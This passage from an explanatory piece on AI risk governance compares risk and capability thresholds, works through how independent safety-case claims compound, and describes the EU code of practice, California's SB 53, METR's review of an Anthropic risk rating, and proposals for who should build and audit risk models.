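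Koessler and colleagues would usually apply the threshold to the risk that AI adds, measured in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. They warn about including rival companies' systems in the baseline. If every company does this, each can claim to add almost no risk while the total risk keeps growing.

### Should risk estimates decide?

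Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think risk estimates are too unreliable for a company to decide whether to release a new AI model just by checking that its estimated risk is below the threshold. They would give risk estimates a larger role if the estimates improve. They also think regulators are the most legitimate people to choose the thresholds.

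American nuclear regulators similarly use numerical safety goals for people living near a plant to judge whether plants in general need new safety requirements.

Righetti's model can illustrate the procedure. Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model may add at most 0.05 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. If AI changes only the science graduates' success rate in the laboratory, the added risk reaches this limit when that rate rises from 1% to about 2.6%. The company makes this success rate its capability threshold, and then only has to test how much AI helps in the laboratory.

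If three times as many science graduates want to start an epidemic as Righetti assumed, the threshold should have been about 1.5%. This guess about intent affects every release, although nobody discusses it when testing a new model. Capability can also be hard to measure. The biology trial's interval was too wide for a trial of that size to distinguish 1.5% from 2.6%.

Koessler and colleagues' approach has the advantage that the company makes the difficult guesses before it has a finished product to sell. To limit the temptation to produce low estimates, they suggest asking different people to estimate different steps, without estimating the total, but these people may then have different attacks in mind.

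The case for using risk estimates directly is strongest once an AI model has passed a capability threshold. Astra has passed OpenAI's highest threshold for cybersecurity, so the company now has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough, and passing the threshold doesn't show whether they are. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as defences change. Koessler and colleagues wrote in 2024, when developers could still treat their highest thresholds as a long way off.

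Jackson and colleagues urge caution about using current estimates to declare an AI model safe, because most risk models cover only some of the possible scenarios. Their totals are therefore closer to lower limits on the risk. A lower limit above the threshold is good evidence that the risk is too high, but one below it doesn't show that the risk is acceptable.

### Probabilities in safety cases

Small doubts add up in a safety case, as the earlier example of ten claims showed. If the argument needs 20 independent claims, each 99% certain, the chance that they are all true is

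0.99²⁰ = 0.82

There is therefore an 18% chance that at least one claim is false. To be 99% certain that all 20 are true, the developer would need to be about 99.95% certain of each, and few claims about AI have evidence that strong.

An AI model can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so the 18% is not the chance of a catastrophe. If a false claim led to a catastrophe one time in 100, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.18%. The developer needs a risk model, or at least a careful guess, to estimate how often a false claim would lead to a catastrophe.

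The calculation also overstates the chance that at least one claim is false when the claims depend on the same evidence. If all 20 were true or false together, the chance that they are all true would be 99%. Shared evidence has the opposite effect when a developer offers two separate arguments, either of which would be enough. If each has an 18% chance of failing and they are independent, both fail only 3% of the time. If both depend on the same test, a misleading result makes them fail together, so the second argument adds very little.

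### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin to enforce the rules behind the code in August 2026.

The code's text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, calls for developers to write risk scenarios. Measure 3.3 then requires them to model each systemic risk with methods that are at least state of the art, and Measure 3.4 requires them to estimate its probability and severity. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" or a percentage range paired with a range of damage in euros.

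Developers must also divide each main risk into levels based on what the AI model can do, and may add risk estimates. This approach is close to what Koessler and colleagues recommend. A developer may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a safety margin. The margin should take account of how accurate similar past assessments were, so a developer that never checks its old estimates will struggle to justify its margin. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out the margin.

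Before release, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risk and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This resembles a safety case, although the code doesn't require the developer to give probabilities for its claims.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on disclosure. Developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments before they deploy a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For models used internally, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The law covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures set a level of severity but not an acceptable probability, and a risk threshold needs both. Jackson and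 colleagues note that the law, like the European code, leaves the method of assessment largely undefined.

The best-known company ratings, such as Anthropic's "low" and OpenAI's "Critical", are not numerical. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. In 2026, Ziosi and colleagues still described capability thresholds as best practice among developers.

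Outside reviewers can challenge a verbal rating. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report rated the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development as "very low". Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR (2026) also published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make.

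### Who should build and audit the models

Jackson and colleagues compare two designs for cyber risk models. Murray and colleagues' design follows particular attacks step by step and estimates the yearly damage. The other, which Jackson and several colleagues proposed in an earlier paper, uses a Bayesian network of attackers, defences and AI capabilities to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a set limit. Crossing it could trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. (The workshop paper's authors include people who worked on each design, so they are not neutral judges.)

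The step-by-step design is more useful for choosing safeguards because it shows where each one would interrupt an attack. The network includes defences more fully and its result bears directly on the limit, but it gives less detail about any one attack. Jackson and colleagues expect the field to need several models for different decisions. They also favour keeping each model small, partly because adding factors increases the number of pairs that might be correlated. Going from five factors to ten raises that number from 10 to 45.

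The workshop participants disagreed on who should build these models. Some thought AI developers should at least produce the basic version, because they create the risk. Outside evaluators would then challenge it with their own information. Participants warned against letting one organisation help a developer with its model and later audit the same model.

Neither developers nor governments have all the necessary information. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their systems can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weaknesses in society's defences. Companies may be reluctant to give sensitive data to a regulator that could punish them. Workshop participants therefore suggested creating an independent body to collect reports, modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation safety, and legally protecting companies that report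 a danger in good faith.

They also supported publishing a model's general findings while giving the detailed scenarios and figures only to trusted organisations. This would keep useful instructions from attackers, but most outsiders couldn't check the calculation. An auditor with full access could check it for them, provided the developer can't choose the auditor or block the results.

Another proposal was a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which compares many independent models and reports on them together. Participants noted that governments can pressure the panel because it works by consensus, and that its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change. A similar body for AI would face pressure from companies as well as governments. A smaller group of specialists could work faster, but might find it harder to win trust or access companies' data.
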